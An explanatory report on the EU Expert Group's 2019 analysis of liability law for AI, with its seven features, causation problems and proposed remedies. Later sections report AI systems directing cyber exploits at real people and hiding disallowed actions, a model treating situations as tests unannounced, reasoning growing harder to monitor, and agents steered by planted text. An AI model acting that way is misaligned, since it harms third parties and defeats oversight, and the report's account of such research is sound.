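# The European Commission Expert Group's Analysis of Why AI and Other Digital Technologies Strain Liability Law

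## The 2019 report and the liability law it examined

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) is a report on who should pay when AI and related technologies cause harm. The independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wrote it after the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, asked whether existing law was adequate. The group compared the liability laws of EU member states and named seven features of these technologies that make those laws harder to apply: complexity, opacity, openness, autonomy, limited predictability, data-drivenness and vulnerability. The group's term "emerging digital technologies" covers AI, advanced robotics, the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection), distributed ledgers such as blockchains, and similar technologies.

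Most of the analysis concerns tort law, which governs when someone must compensate another for harm, whether or not they have a contract.

### Authors and mandate

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose legislation on liability for robots and AI. The Commission sought advice first, and in March 2018 it set up an expert group with two formations. One looked at the EU's existing directive on defective products. Freshfields, a law firm that attended the first meeting, reports in *Commission expert group discusses reform of the EU Product Liability Directive* that this formation brought together representatives of governments, organisations and private experts. The other, the New Technologies Formation (the Expert Group, for short), wrote the 2019 report.

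The Expert Group had sixteen members from eleven European countries. One member also had ties to the United States. A law firm and a Spanish university attended as observers from the product liability side. The members met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. The report was published on 21 November 2019, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

In its call for applications, the Commission asked the group's members whether existing liability schemes suit a market that now includes AI, advanced robotics and connected devices, and whether those schemes help people take up the technologies by giving investors stability and users trust. The brief therefore went beyond the interests of victims. The members could recommend changes to any national or European law, or propose something new, but only on liability outside contract. The brief also excluded safety rules and technical standards,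 although courts often consider both when deciding whether someone was careless.

The members chose six fields as test cases and called in technical experts for each: autonomous cars, smart homes, blockchain and other distributed ledgers, autonomous healthcare applications, algorithmic decision-making in finance and elsewhere, and drones. The report also contains 27 short invented illustrations. Its analysis is legal reasoning from statutes and hypotheticals, which works well for finding gaps in the rules but poorly for estimating how many people those gaps affect.

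The report carries a disclaimer that it reflects only its authors' views. The following January, Dirk Staudenmayer, who headed the contract law unit in the Commission's justice department, told a European Parliament committee that the report was not the Commission's official line and that the Commission did not yet have a position. Eurosmart, a digital-security industry association, reported his remarks in its briefing *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

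### Liability law in one car accident

Suppose a privately owned self-driving car mounts the pavement and hits a pedestrian, breaking her leg and crushing her laptop. The police close the street, and a café loses a day's takings.

Tort law compensates only some kinds of damage. Every legal system in the EU recognises injury to a person and damage to physical property. Some systems refuse to compensate pure economic loss, meaning lost money without any injury to a person or to property, in tort, or do so only under extra conditions. Legal systems also differ on data. The German Civil Code limits "things" to physical objects, while the Austrian code does not, so deleted files may count as damaged property in Austria but not in Germany. The Expert Group did not think AI called the existing range of compensable harm into question, but it expected some types of loss to come up more often.

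The pedestrian must also show causation, a link between her injury and something the defendant is responsible for. The link she must show depends on whom she sues and on which legal ground.

Under fault liability, the general rule in most of Europe, the pedestrian must show that the defendant intentionally or negligently broke a duty of care and that the breach led to her injury. Statutes spell out some of these duties, but courts often have to work out after the event what a careful person would have done. The pedestrian has a claim if the car's owner ignored a safety update and the car left the road as a result, but not if the owner did everything properly. A few countries (Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary and Slovakia) presume fault in general and require the defendant to disprove it.

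Strict liability does not depend on fault. Legislators began applying it to trains in the nineteenth century, and later to motor vehicles, power lines and nuclear plants. The law permits the activity, but whoever runs it for their own benefit must pay when its particular risk causes harm. Germany's Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a vehicle strictly liable, and the German legislature deliberately kept that rule when it adapted the act to automated vehicles. An injured pedestrian therefore has to show only that the car's operation injured her, and does not have to explain why it swerved. In exchange, strict liability statutes often cap the amount a victim can recover, partly so that insurers will cover the risk.

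Her position would depend on the country. Malta relies on fault for traffic accidents generally. In Spain, strict liability would cover the injury to her leg but not the damage to her laptop, because a fault rule still governs property damage caused by motor vehicles. Italy's traffic regime presupposes a driver, which makes it awkward to apply to a driverless car. People inside the car can be worse off than people outside it. Greek and Dutch law exclude passengers from strict traffic liability, although Dutch insurers have agreed to pay them anyway since April 2017. An owner hurt in a single-vehicle crash generally has no claim under the traffic rules.

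Vicarious liability makes a principal, such as a delivery company, liable for harm done by a helper, such as its driver. In some countries, it is enough that the driver acted under the company's direction and for its benefit. In Germany, the company can avoid liability by proving that it chose and supervised the driver with care. Austrian law is narrower still and, outside special cases, makes the company liable only if the driver was unfit for the work or the company knew the driver was dangerous. All of these rules presuppose a human helper. Among other questions, the Expert Group set out to settle whether a company that replaces its driver with software should be liable for the software in the same way.

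### The 1985 Product Liability Directive

The pedestrian can also claim against the manufacturer. Under the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), usually called the Product Liability Directive, a producer must pay for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if the producer was not careless. Article 4 requires the victim to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between the two. A product is defective when it lacks the safety "which a person is entitled to expect", given how the producer presented it, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and when it went into circulation. So besides showing that the car hit her, the pedestrian has to prove that it was less safe than the public could expect and that this defect caused the collision.

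The Directive defines "producer" broadly to include the maker of a component, the firm that puts its brand on the product, the importer into the EU, and a supplier who cannot say where the product came from. It limits "damage" to death, personal injury, and harm to property above a threshold of 500 ECU (the accounting unit that preceded the euro). The victim must also have used the property mainly for private purposes, so the Directive does not cover damage to a laptop used mainly for work.

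The producer escapes liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the producer put the product into circulation. It also escapes liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at that time, which is the development risk defence. Member states could refuse to allow this second defence, but most adopted it. The victim's rights under the Directive expire ten years after the producer put the product into circulation, unless she has already sued.

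The 1985 directive was written for physical objects that are finished when they leave the factory. It defined "product" as movable things plus electricity, and in 2019 it was still unclear whether that included software, particularly software supplied separately from the device. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026; older products stay under the 1985 rules.

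In 2019 the Directive was also one of the few parts of tort law that the EU had harmonised. The others were some aspects of liability for data protection breaches and damages claims for breaches of competition law. EU law required insurance for motor vehicles and gave accident victims a direct claim against the insurer, so in practice an insurer would probably pay the pedestrian and might then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. But national law still determined whether anyone was liable to her. The Expert Group was cautious about how much further harmonisation could achieve, because experience with the Directive showed that unifying only parts of liability law does not always produce uniform results.

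### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof decides who loses if a fact cannot be established, normally the victim. The standard of proof is how convinced the court must be before it treats the fact as established. According to the Expert Group, most civil-law systems, the codified systems of continental Europe, traditionally require near certainty, or at least a high degree of probability, while common-law countries such as Ireland require a probability greater than 50%.

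Suppose the pedestrian sues the manufacturer for €100,000, and the evidence makes it 70% likely that a defect in the braking software caused the accident. A common-law court awards her the full amount, while a court that requires near-certainty awards her nothing. Under the traditional all-or-nothing approach, neither court awards her €70,000 to reflect the 70% likelihood.

The standard of proof also affects how much a victim gains when the law reverses the burden, so that the defendant must disprove a fact. If near-certainty means 90%, the pedestrian wins before the reversal only if her version is at least 90% likely. Afterwards the manufacturer wins only if *its* version is at least 90% likely, so she wins whenever hers is more than 10% likely. She therefore gains every case in which her version is between 10% and 90% likely. At a standard of just over 50%, the reversal changes the result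 almost only when the two versions are equally likely. This calculation omits other effects, such as the pressure a reversed burden puts on a defendant to produce its records, but the same reform could still be a large change in Austria and a modest one in Ireland.

### From four characteristics to seven

The Expert Group's list of features built on earlier work by the Commission's staff. On 25 April 2018, the month after the Commission created the group, the staff published *Liability for emerging digital technologies*, a working document intended as a first overview of the problem and a basis for the experts' work. It names four characteristics of the new technologies and explains each in chapter 3.

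Complexity arises because physical parts, software, data, data-processing services and connectivity depend on one another, so it may be hard to find the root cause of a failure or the person responsible. Autonomy means that a machine can interpret its surroundings, learn new behaviour and act without human intervention. Reliance on data means that faulty or corrupted data can make a sound system malfunction. Supplying data may count as a service, which would put it outside the 1985 Directive. Openness means that software can be extended, updated and patched after the sale, sometimes by third parties. An update usually closes a security hole, but it can also add or remove functions and so change the risk.

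The four categories the experts inherited were rough. Annex I of the working document applies them to the Internet of Things and then to AI, and their meanings start to change. Complexity means many actors and many dependencies for the Internet of Things, but for AI it means that AI can learn from other AI. In chapter 3, openness was about updates after the sale. For AI, it means that AI can create new products or deliver services in combination with hardware, which has little to do with updates.

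The Expert Group kept all four, citing the pages containing chapter 3 and the annex in a footnote, and added three headings. Two of these were already in the working document under other names. The experts listed predictability separately, whereas the European Commission staff had treated unpredictable behaviour as a consequence of autonomy combined with self-learning. The experts also used the heading of vulnerability for hacking, which the staff had mentioned as one way data becomes corrupted, and cyber-attacks, which the staff had covered in a separate case study.

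Opacity comes closest to being a new point in the experts' report. The staff document says that a homeowner may struggle to trace a fault through a house full of connected devices, but that difficulty comes from the number of parts. The experts also considered a single algorithm that has evolved through self-learning, whose effects people can test without really understanding how it produces them.

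Commission staff had used drones, cars, smart homes and cyber-attacks as test cases. The experts kept the first three and added healthcare, distributed ledgers and algorithmic decision-making. Staff acknowledged that they had to work with assumptions because the technologies were not yet in mass use and there were no liability cases or court decisions to rely on. They did describe some real crashes, including one in Arizona in March 2018 in which an Uber car in autonomous mode hit and killed a woman, but the facts of that crash were still unclear when they wrote.

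### The overall verdict

The Expert Group concluded that the laws of the member states give victims of the new technologies "at least basic protection". But it added that the features of these technologies may make it harder to give victims a claim in every case where one seems justified, and that the cost may fall on the wrong person. It favored adjusting existing rules, and Inside Privacy likewise read the report as proposing less than a complete overhaul.

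The experts were less satisfied with product liability law than the Commission's staff had been. The European Commission document describes the 1985 Directive as having adequately covered products with embedded software so far. About eighteen months later, the experts called some of the Directive's key concepts inadequate for the potential risks. Both judgements can be true, since the staff were describing experience to date and the experts were considering what might come.

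How well victims are protected depends heavily on the technology. The pedestrian is better protected than most, because most countries have special liability rules for motor vehicles and all of them require insurance. Most other connected systems have no special regime. If a smart smoke detector fails to sound and the fire spreads next door, the neighbour has no strictly liable keeper or compulsory insurer to claim from. In most countries the neighbour has to prove that somebody was at fault or that a product was defective, and the evidence may be in the detector's firmware.

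## The seven features and whether they form one problem

One of the Expert Group's examples is a smoke detector that fails to sound. If bad wiring caused the failure, the fault may be visible. If a firmware error caused it, someone has to analyse the code and check whether it suits the hardware. If machine learning shaped that code, even a careful reading may not explain much. The experts intended the seven features to capture how the firmware fault differs from the wiring fault. They listed the features in the first of their 34 key findings and explained each in a short paragraph.

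### What each feature means

Complexity refers to the many parts and businesses behind a product, as it did in the Commission staff's 2018 list. The experts also included the intricacy of the algorithms. A self-driving car may exchange data with other cars, connected road equipment and various cloud services, and a different company may run each one. After a crash, the cause could lie in any of these or in how two of them interacted.

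Opacity means that people cannot follow how a technology produced its result. Programmers write conventional software as instructions that other programmers can read, given time and money. In machine learning, developers run a program that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs match the examples well enough, and none of those numbers represents a rule. Suppose a smoke detector has learned to ignore cooking fumes and then ignores a real fire. Engineers can blow smoke at it repeatedly and record when the alarm sounds, yet still not find out why it missed the fire. The experts added that opacity can even hide a technology's involvement in the harm.

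Openness covers updates after the sale and the outside input that a product needs to work. The experts described a privately owned self-driving car whose producer keeps supplying navigation from the cloud, revises the maps, and updates the driving software with what it learns from the whole fleet. The buyer gets both a car and a continuing service, and if the car crashes, it may be running different software from when it left the factory. Openness can also make products safer. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) includes the example of a 2017 recall in which a smartphone maker sent out an update that cut the recalled phones' battery capacity to zero so that people would stop using them.

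The experts use "autonomy" to mean two different things. The first is acting with little or no human supervision. The owner of a self-driving car, for example, chooses the time and destination, while software chooses the route and speed. The second is self-modification, in which a system alters its original algorithms using data it collects in operation, and also adjusts which data it uses and how much weight they get. A system can act unsupervised without ever modifying itself, which matters for AI today.

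The fifth heading, "predictability", covers the concern that these systems are not predictable enough. Programmers of conventional software decide in advance how it will respond to each kind of input, but many newer systems classify inputs that nobody listed beforehand and select responses that nobody programmed. In one of the experts' illustrations, a hospital's surgical robot injures a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction unrelated to the robot's condition on delivery. The experts did not say what went wrong, so the illustration shows what unpredictability would mean for a patient but not how it would come about.

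A data-driven system relies on information that nobody installed in advance, such as readings from its own sensors or feeds from outside suppliers. That information can be wrong or missing, and the software can misread good data. A car may crash because roadside equipment sent it the wrong signal. The experts were mainly describing data that arrives while the system is running, but faulty data can also affect a system before it runs. The European Commission gave the example of fruit-picking robots whose algorithms already classified objects with a success rate above 90%. A gap in the datasets behind those algorithms could still lead a robot to injure an animal or a person.

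Vulnerability is exposure to attack, which can make a system malfunction or dangerously change its features. Germany notified the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products about a passenger car with possible security gaps in its radio. An intruder could have reached the car's connected controls through the radio and caused an accident. Iceland reported a children's smart watch with security so weak that a stranger could have used it to track or contact the wearer, although the watch would not have hurt a child directly.

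### How the features depend on one another

The experts' definitions link several of the features. They described opacity as a result of complexity, because the more complex a technology becomes, the less its users and the people exposed to it can follow what it does. They traced vulnerability to openness, because intruders can use the same ports and wireless links that receive updates. They attributed poor predictability to how much outside data a system can process and how sophisticated the AI processing it is. The European Commission later linked opacity to unpredictability, since people who cannot see how a system reaches its decisions will struggle to predict them.

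Because of these links, a manufacturer can rarely remove one feature without affecting the others. Blocking outside input would make a car harder to hack, but the car would lose its live maps, and the manufacturer could not quickly fix flaws it discovered after the sale.

The links also mean that the seven features are fewer than seven separate problems. Poor predictability describes what people can know about a product as a result of how it works, including its complexity, openness and reliance on data. A legislator who treated unpredictability as a reason for reform in addition to the autonomy and outside data that produce it would count the same difficulty twice.

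### The argument from combined effect

The Expert Group wrote that liability law has developed over many centuries and survived earlier upheavals, and that in principle it can cope with digital technologies too. Its second key finding is that each change may be gradual, but the scale of the change, the range and frequency of the situations affected, and the combined effect cause disruption.

Digital technologies strain liability rules because legislators and courts developed those rules decades or centuries ago, around what the experts called a "primarily anthropocentric and monocausal model of inflicting harm". In this model, a person does one thing and it causes the injury. When a driver looks away and hits a cyclist, for example, a court has a single event to examine and can judge the driver using its long experience of how careful people drive.

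Courts have also long dealt with cases that depart from this model in one respect. If a machine has many parts, a court can ask who assembled it. If nobody quite understands why a machine fails, experience with thousands of identical machines may show that it tends to fail. A self-driving car departs from the model in several respects at once. Its assembler may share control with a map supplier and a cloud service, so knowing who assembled it does less to settle who is liable. Each update may change how it drives, so past experience with the same type of car is a weaker guide. The usual way of dealing with one feature often works only if another is absent. The experts did not spell this out, but it is a good reason to think that the features cause more trouble together than they would separately.

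Frequency matters because courts can handle an occasional odd case by stretching a rule, but this gets harder when odd cases arrive every week. Connected products can also fail together. The experts warned that damage can spread rapidly through a densely interconnected society. For example, a single bad update could reach every car in a fleet overnight. But the experts offered no numbers, which this part of the argument needs, so their case that the features *could* combine to disrupt liability law is much stronger than their case that this often happens.

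### One category or many

Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, reject the starting point that lawyers can usefully generalise about "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies" as a class. People use the term AI for whatever is at the technical frontier and tend to drop it once a technology becomes ordinary. The scope of a liability rule for AI would therefore keep changing, and businesses could not be sure whether it applied to them.

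They also deny that the technologies share the features. Designers of robotic prostheses do not pursue autonomy, because they want the device to follow the wearer's commands smoothly. Where autonomy exists, it ranges from that of a robot vacuum cleaner to that of an expert system, and it raises different concerns in share trading than in medical advice. The same goes for the ability to learn.

Bertolini and Episcopo propose that legislators address each class of application separately, asking whether insurers are willing to cover it, which interests are at stake, how large the losses could be, and whether victims could have one obvious party to sue. Liability law already works largely this way. Medical malpractice, traffic accidents, nuclear accidents and harm done by animals all have their own rules, and doctors and stockbrokers should not be subject to the same rules just because both use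 AI.

As evidence, they point to the 1985 Product Liability Directive, which on paper applies to all products alike. In practice, they write, it has suited simple products, very large losses such as those from medicines, and disputes between sophisticated parties. Claims over more technologically advanced products are less frequent, and victims often bring them under national law instead. They attribute this to the sums at stake being small compared with the cost of suing. The example is a fair warning about general rules, but it supports their remedy less well, because the same problem would discourage a claim just as much under a law written for smart appliances.

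Christiane Wendehorst, a member of the Expert Group, later sorted the challenges by technology. Wendehorst assigned autonomy and opacity to AI, and complexity, openness and vulnerability to the Internet of Things. For distributed ledgers, Wendehorst added two new headings, "distributedness" and "anonymity", because the risk can arise from the interaction of very many people, some of whom nobody can identify.

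Wendehorst merged two of the original seven headings into others. Predictability became part of autonomy, which Wendehorst defined as a certain lack of predictability in how software reacts to unfamiliar situations, and data feeds became part of openness. Wendehorst also acknowledged that complexity and openness are hard to tell apart. Complexity is more about how many components depend on one another, and openness is more about how those components keep changing. If a smart watering system floods a house, the fault may lie in the system itself, in a humidity sensor the owner bought separately, or in another company's weather data.

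The regrouping gives the critics part of what they wanted and exposes a gap in the 2019 list. The experts used distributed ledgers as one of their six test cases, but none of the seven features describes the difficulty of finding a defendant among anonymous participants. Complexity comes closest because it involves many actors. Products, however, are harder to sort than technologies. A self-driving car, for example, is both an AI system and a connected device, so it has all five features that Wendehorst divided between the two.

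The Expert Group had anticipated the complaint about uniform rules, since its fourth key finding is that the technologies and their risks are too diverse for any single solution to suit them all. It therefore recommended stricter treatment for a delivery robot on a public street than for a smart appliance at home. Bertolini and Episcopo find that the group's method contradicts this position, because the experts analysed all the technologies together and then distinguished only between high and low risk, without adequate criteria for doing so.

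The concession is a reasonable answer on remedies. The experts kept fault liability, strict liability and product liability side by side and gave some criteria for choosing among them, such as an object's weight and speed and whether the public is exposed to it. But the concession is a weak answer on the diagnosis, because the disruption in the second key finding comes from several changes acting together and so can arise only in a product that has several of them. A connected self-driving car has all seven features. A prosthesis that simply follows commands has fewer, and so does an AI model that reads X-rays on an offline computer. The list is useful for questioning a particular product, but it does not establish that all "emerging digital technologies" share one problem.

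### Do deployed systems keep learning?

The experts' account of autonomy relied heavily on systems that rewrite themselves in use. The European Commission qualified this account in a footnote in February 2020, three months after the experts' report appeared. It explained that "self-learning" had so far mostly meant learning during training. Machines did not have to keep learning after deployment, and they normally stopped, especially in healthcare. The Commission inferred that, at this stage, autonomous behaviour did not imply that a product was performing tasks its developers had not foreseen.

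The factual part of the footnote still describes most AI fairly well. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), has founded a company with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. The venture capital firm that interviewed them called the episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in presenting the lack of continuous learning as a defect, but they would have had little reason to found the company if deployed models already learned this way.

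One obstacle to learning after deployment is forgetting, where a model trained on new data gets worse at what it did before. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied this problem with five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch. The data covered 25 product configurations, introduced over time, and a model had to learn each new one without losing accuracy on the older ones still in operation. Continual-learning methods, which are designed to limit forgetting, improved cost-related indicators by more than 40% over alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning. So learning after deployment is practical in at least some industrial settings. But the models in this study learned when new configurations entered production, which is closer to the experts' idea of openness, where a system receives regular updates, than to a machine that changes itself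 unnoticed.

The difference affects any later investigation. If a model changes only when its developer releases a new version, someone decided on each change, and the developer can keep the old version and test it again after an accident. A model that altered itself a little every day would leave no such record unless its developer saved one.

The Commission's inference has held up less well than its facts, because a model that has stopped learning can still encounter a situation that its training did not cover. Wendehorst gave the example of driving software trained on many images of oncoming traffic, but none against a blazing sunset. The software may misjudge that scene on its first day on the road, without having changed at all. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), an account of research at the AI company Anthropic, reports more serious examples, in which the company's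 Claude models and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have attempted to cover up disallowed actions. The experts' description of systems acting with little supervision and in unexpected ways therefore fits AI in 2026 better than it fitted AI in 2019, even though such behavior has mostly not required self-modification.

### How far can people explain what a model did?

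When the Expert Group called learned algorithms black boxes, researchers had few tools for looking inside them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, have since built more. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in writing, and a third to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, although it had not said so in its output. Because the training did not directly reward accurate descriptions, the researchers checked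 these findings by independent methods.

Others are more optimistic about reading networks directly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that individual neurons, the small computing units of a network, are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. Their co-author Nick Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, offering the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In a sympathetic reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques carry over to models with unpublished designs, though some of the work probably does. Understanding most neurons would also not be enough for a court, which would want to know why the system did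 what it did at a particular moment. That depends on very many neurons acting together.

Two leading laboratories have adopted more modest research goals. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems with measurable results. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, from seeking a full understanding of a model's mechanisms toward work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that a simpler source of evidence, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, may be getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

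Explanations can also be wrong in a way that is hard to notice. *THE DEAD SALMONS OF AI INTERPRETABILITY* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Several popular interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations for neural networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report its uncertainty. A judge would have reason to ask the same of an expert who fluently explains why a car's software made it swerve.

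The experts' description of AI as a "black box" is therefore too strong in 2026, at least for the developer. It remains close to the truth for people outside the company, because most of these methods need access to the model's internal activity.

### Manipulation without a break-in

The experts pictured an attacker who breaches a system's security through the channels built for updates and data. AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by browsing, reading messages and running programs, have a further weakness because they take in instructions and information as the same kind of text. A document that an agent reads for its content can also steer what it does next, and the person who planted the text may never have broken into anything. Data-drivenness and vulnerability are therefore hard to separate in an agent, since a misleading web page is both a bad input and an attack.

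The 2019 definition of vulnerability also treats the technology only as a target. Some of the incidents Lindsey reports are exploits that AI systems directed at other people's systems. The victim of such an attack may own no AI, and the feature that matters most is the attacking system's autonomy.

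## How the features can leave victims without compensation

A loss stays with the person who suffers it unless there is a convincing reason for the law to move it to someone else. In its third key finding, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies named three ways existing rules can get this wrong. The loss may fall on the wrong person, a victim may receive less than someone hurt in the same way by a human or an older machine, or a good claim may be too expensive to bring.

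The experts use the self-driving car to show how a loss can fall on the wrong person. The owner of an ordinary car decides when, where and how to use it, maintains it and benefits from it, and so can usually prevent or insure against accidents most cheaply. With a self-driving car, the producer takes over much of that control, including maintenance, and may therefore be the better person to hold liable. An injured pedestrian might not notice the difference, because the owner's insurer may pay in full either way.

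Victims can go without compensation when the law treats harm by a machine differently from harm by a person. If a surgeon's misconduct injures a patient, the hospital is liable under national rules on vicarious liability. But the surgical robot in the experts' example could cause the same injury through a malfunction nobody could have foreseen. If the hospital was careful, the robot was sound when it left the factory, and no human helper did anything wrong, the patient may have no claim in tort. This breaches what the experts called functional equivalence, the principle that a victim should not be worse off because a machine did a person's job. The experts also noted that contract law may protect patients, so the gap is widest for people who have no contract with whoever runs the machine.

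The problem of cost is clearest in a small claim. A neighbour with €4,000 of fire damage might need a €10,000 analysis of a smoke detector's firmware (both figures are invented). Even if the losing side eventually has to reimburse the cost of the analysis, the neighbour must pay for it before knowing whether it will find anything.

### Causation

The neighbour can easily prove that the smoke detector stayed silent, but must also link its silence to something a defendant is responsible for. Updates make this harder. An error in the original code points to the producer, an error in a later update points to whoever supplied it, and a missing update may point to the person who failed to install it. The neighbour may need an expert to find out whom to sue.

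When a self-driving car hits a tree, the possible causes include poor design, correct data that the car misread, incorrect data, a bad update and an update that the owner skipped. Legal systems differ on who is liable when any of several causes could have produced the harm. In some, nobody is. Most hold all the possible wrongdoers liable for the whole amount, and a newer approach makes each pay in proportion to the likelihood that it caused the harm. The Expert Group gave the example of a patient whose artery is cut either because the surgeon guided a robot badly or because the robot carried out the surgeon's movements wrongly. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without a given event. Here the answer is uncertain for both events, so in some countries the patient could get no compensation even though one of the two certainly caused the injury.

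Courts can already make it easier for victims to prove their case. They may accept that an accident followed its typical course unless the defendant shows a real possibility that it did not, and they may hold missing log files against the party that should have kept them. But a court needs experience of similar accidents to know what is typical, and it may have none for a new product. EU law also limited how much courts could help victims with proof. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice let French courts presume causation quite freely in vaccine cases, but fully reversing the burden of proof would have infringed Article 4 of the 1985 Product Liability Directive.

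Victims may also miss the deadline for bringing a claim. Other countries allow three to six years for tort claims, but Spain allows one, and a victim may need much of that year to discover that a particular device was involved.

The experts would keep the general rule that victims prove causation, but they would let courts lighten the burden after weighing six factors:

- how likely it is that the technology at least contributed to the harm
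- how likely it is that the cause was either the technology or something else within the same party's sphere
- whether the technology had a known defect
- how well anyone can trace and understand its processes afterwards
- how accessible and comprehensible its data are
- how serious the actual and potential harm is

The Expert Group proposed a firmer rule for products that several companies supply together. For example, a burglar enters a smart home and the alarm system fails to alert the police. One company made the alarm, another made the smart home equipment and a third runs the software platform, and contracts between them govern how the parts work together. If the homeowner can show that the fault lay somewhere among the three, each should be liable for the whole loss. Otherwise companies could protect themselves by splitting one product into several. The internet provider would normally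 not share this liability, because the system works with any connection.

### Fault and vicarious liability

A victim who claims negligence has to show what a careful person would have done, but courts have few established models of how these technologies should work. Suppose a developer used the best knowledge available when it released a system, and the system later responded to an unfamiliar input in a way nobody programmed. The response may not be traceable to any design mistake. The victim would then have to argue that releasing the system, or using it in that setting, was itself careless.

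The Expert Group proposed to fill this gap with more specific duties. Operators would have to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it. Producers would have to design and describe products so that operators can do this, and keep monitoring the products after the sale. In one illustration, a retailer keeps flying delivery drones during a foreseeable storm, and one falls on a passer-by. The retailer was careless to fly at all, so the victim can establish fault without examining the drone's software. The experts would also make the defendant disprove fault where proving it would be disproportionately difficult or costly for the victim. Neither change helps the patient with the surgical robot, because a careful hospital can prove it was not at fault.

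That patient would have to rely on vicarious liability for compensation. The experts recommended that an operator who uses a machine in place of a human helper should be as liable for the machine as for the helper. But many countries hold the operator liable only if the helper misbehaved, and it is unclear what counts as misbehaviour by a robot. The experts reached no final conclusion, but leaned towards judging machines by the human standard until they become better than people at preventing harm, and after that by comparable machines on the market.

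If the robot makes a cut twice as long as a human surgeon would have made, the patient has a claim. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would have made, the patient has to argue that the hospital was careless in not buying a better robot, as a patient might with an X-ray machine. The proposal would also preserve national differences. A German company that can now escape liability by choosing and supervising its driver carefully could presumably do the same with its software.

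### Defects, updates and the development risk defence

Under product liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove a defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public can expect, and the Expert Group asked whether an unpredictable deviation in a learning system's decisions meets that test.

Suppose a car is sound when it leaves the factory, but an update two years later weakens its braking. Under the 1985 Directive, the producer can escape liability because the defect arose later. If the update came directly from a company outside Europe, there may also be no importer to sue. The experts would hold the producer liable for later defects for as long as it controls the updates. The producer would also be liable if it failed to supply an update needed to keep the product safe during the period when it has to provide updates.

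The Expert Group also wanted to remove the development risk defence, which protects a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The key finding would remove the defence for all emerging digital technologies, while the explanation would remove it only where "it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur". For a system that learns from its surroundings, the two versions give nearly the same result. They could differ for a connected kettle that runs conventional software, so a legislator would have to choose between them.

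### Which features support which remedies

The table below matches features to remedies, based on the features that the Expert Group mentioned when it explained its recommendations. The 2019 report contains no such table.

| Features | Gap for the victim | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity, opacity | Cannot show what caused the harm | Lighter burden of proving causation; duty to log |
| Complexity, opacity | Cannot tell which of several suppliers was responsible | Joint liability for suppliers of one unit, including when another liable party seeks repayment |
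| Opacity, openness, autonomy, limited predictability | Cannot establish how safe the product should have been, or that it fell short | Reversed burden of proving a defect |
| Opacity, openness, autonomy, limited predictability | Cannot establish the standard of care or its breach | Reversed burden of proving fault |
| Complexity, openness, vulnerability | Faces dangers, such as hacking, that older safety rules do not address | New safety rules, with a reversed burden for whoever breaks them |
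| Autonomy | Cannot attribute a machine's action to a person | Liability matching that for a human helper |
| Openness | A product becomes unsafe after the sale | Producer liability for updates it controls; duty to monitor |
| Limited predictability | Producer argues that nobody could have discovered the defect | No development risk defence |

The experts listed and defined data-drivenness but never cited it as a reason for a remedy. Some of their proposals cover bad data anyway. For example, a producer would be liable for a faulty navigation service supplied with its agreement. But if independent roadside equipment sends a car the wrong signal, the car's producer may not have agreed to the signal being supplied, and the victim may have to prove that whoever ran the equipment was at fault.

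Strict liability for operators is also missing, because the experts based it mainly on the danger of the activity. They wrote that strict liability is appropriate when a technology may typically cause significant harm, comparable to the risks that already carry strict liability, and that novelty alone does not justify it. So the case for strict liability, the reform that would remove the most problems of proof, depends little on the list of seven features.

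### The delivery robot

In another of the experts' illustrations, a retailer's small delivery robot injures a pedestrian and nobody can establish why. The Expert Group listed possible causes but not their likelihoods. As an invented example, these might be 30% for an original defect, 25% for an update the retailer failed to install, 15% for overloading by an employee, 15% for a hacker, 10% for teenagers who jumped on the robot and 5% for a falling roof tile.

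Each cause is less than 50% likely, so the pedestrian cannot prove any of them even in a country with the lower standard of proof. But the defect, the missed update and the overloading add up to 70%. If all three are attributed to the retailer, they are together much more likely than the outside causes, so the experts would require the retailer to prove that none of the three caused the accident. The retailer would probably fail, because the outside causes total only 30%.

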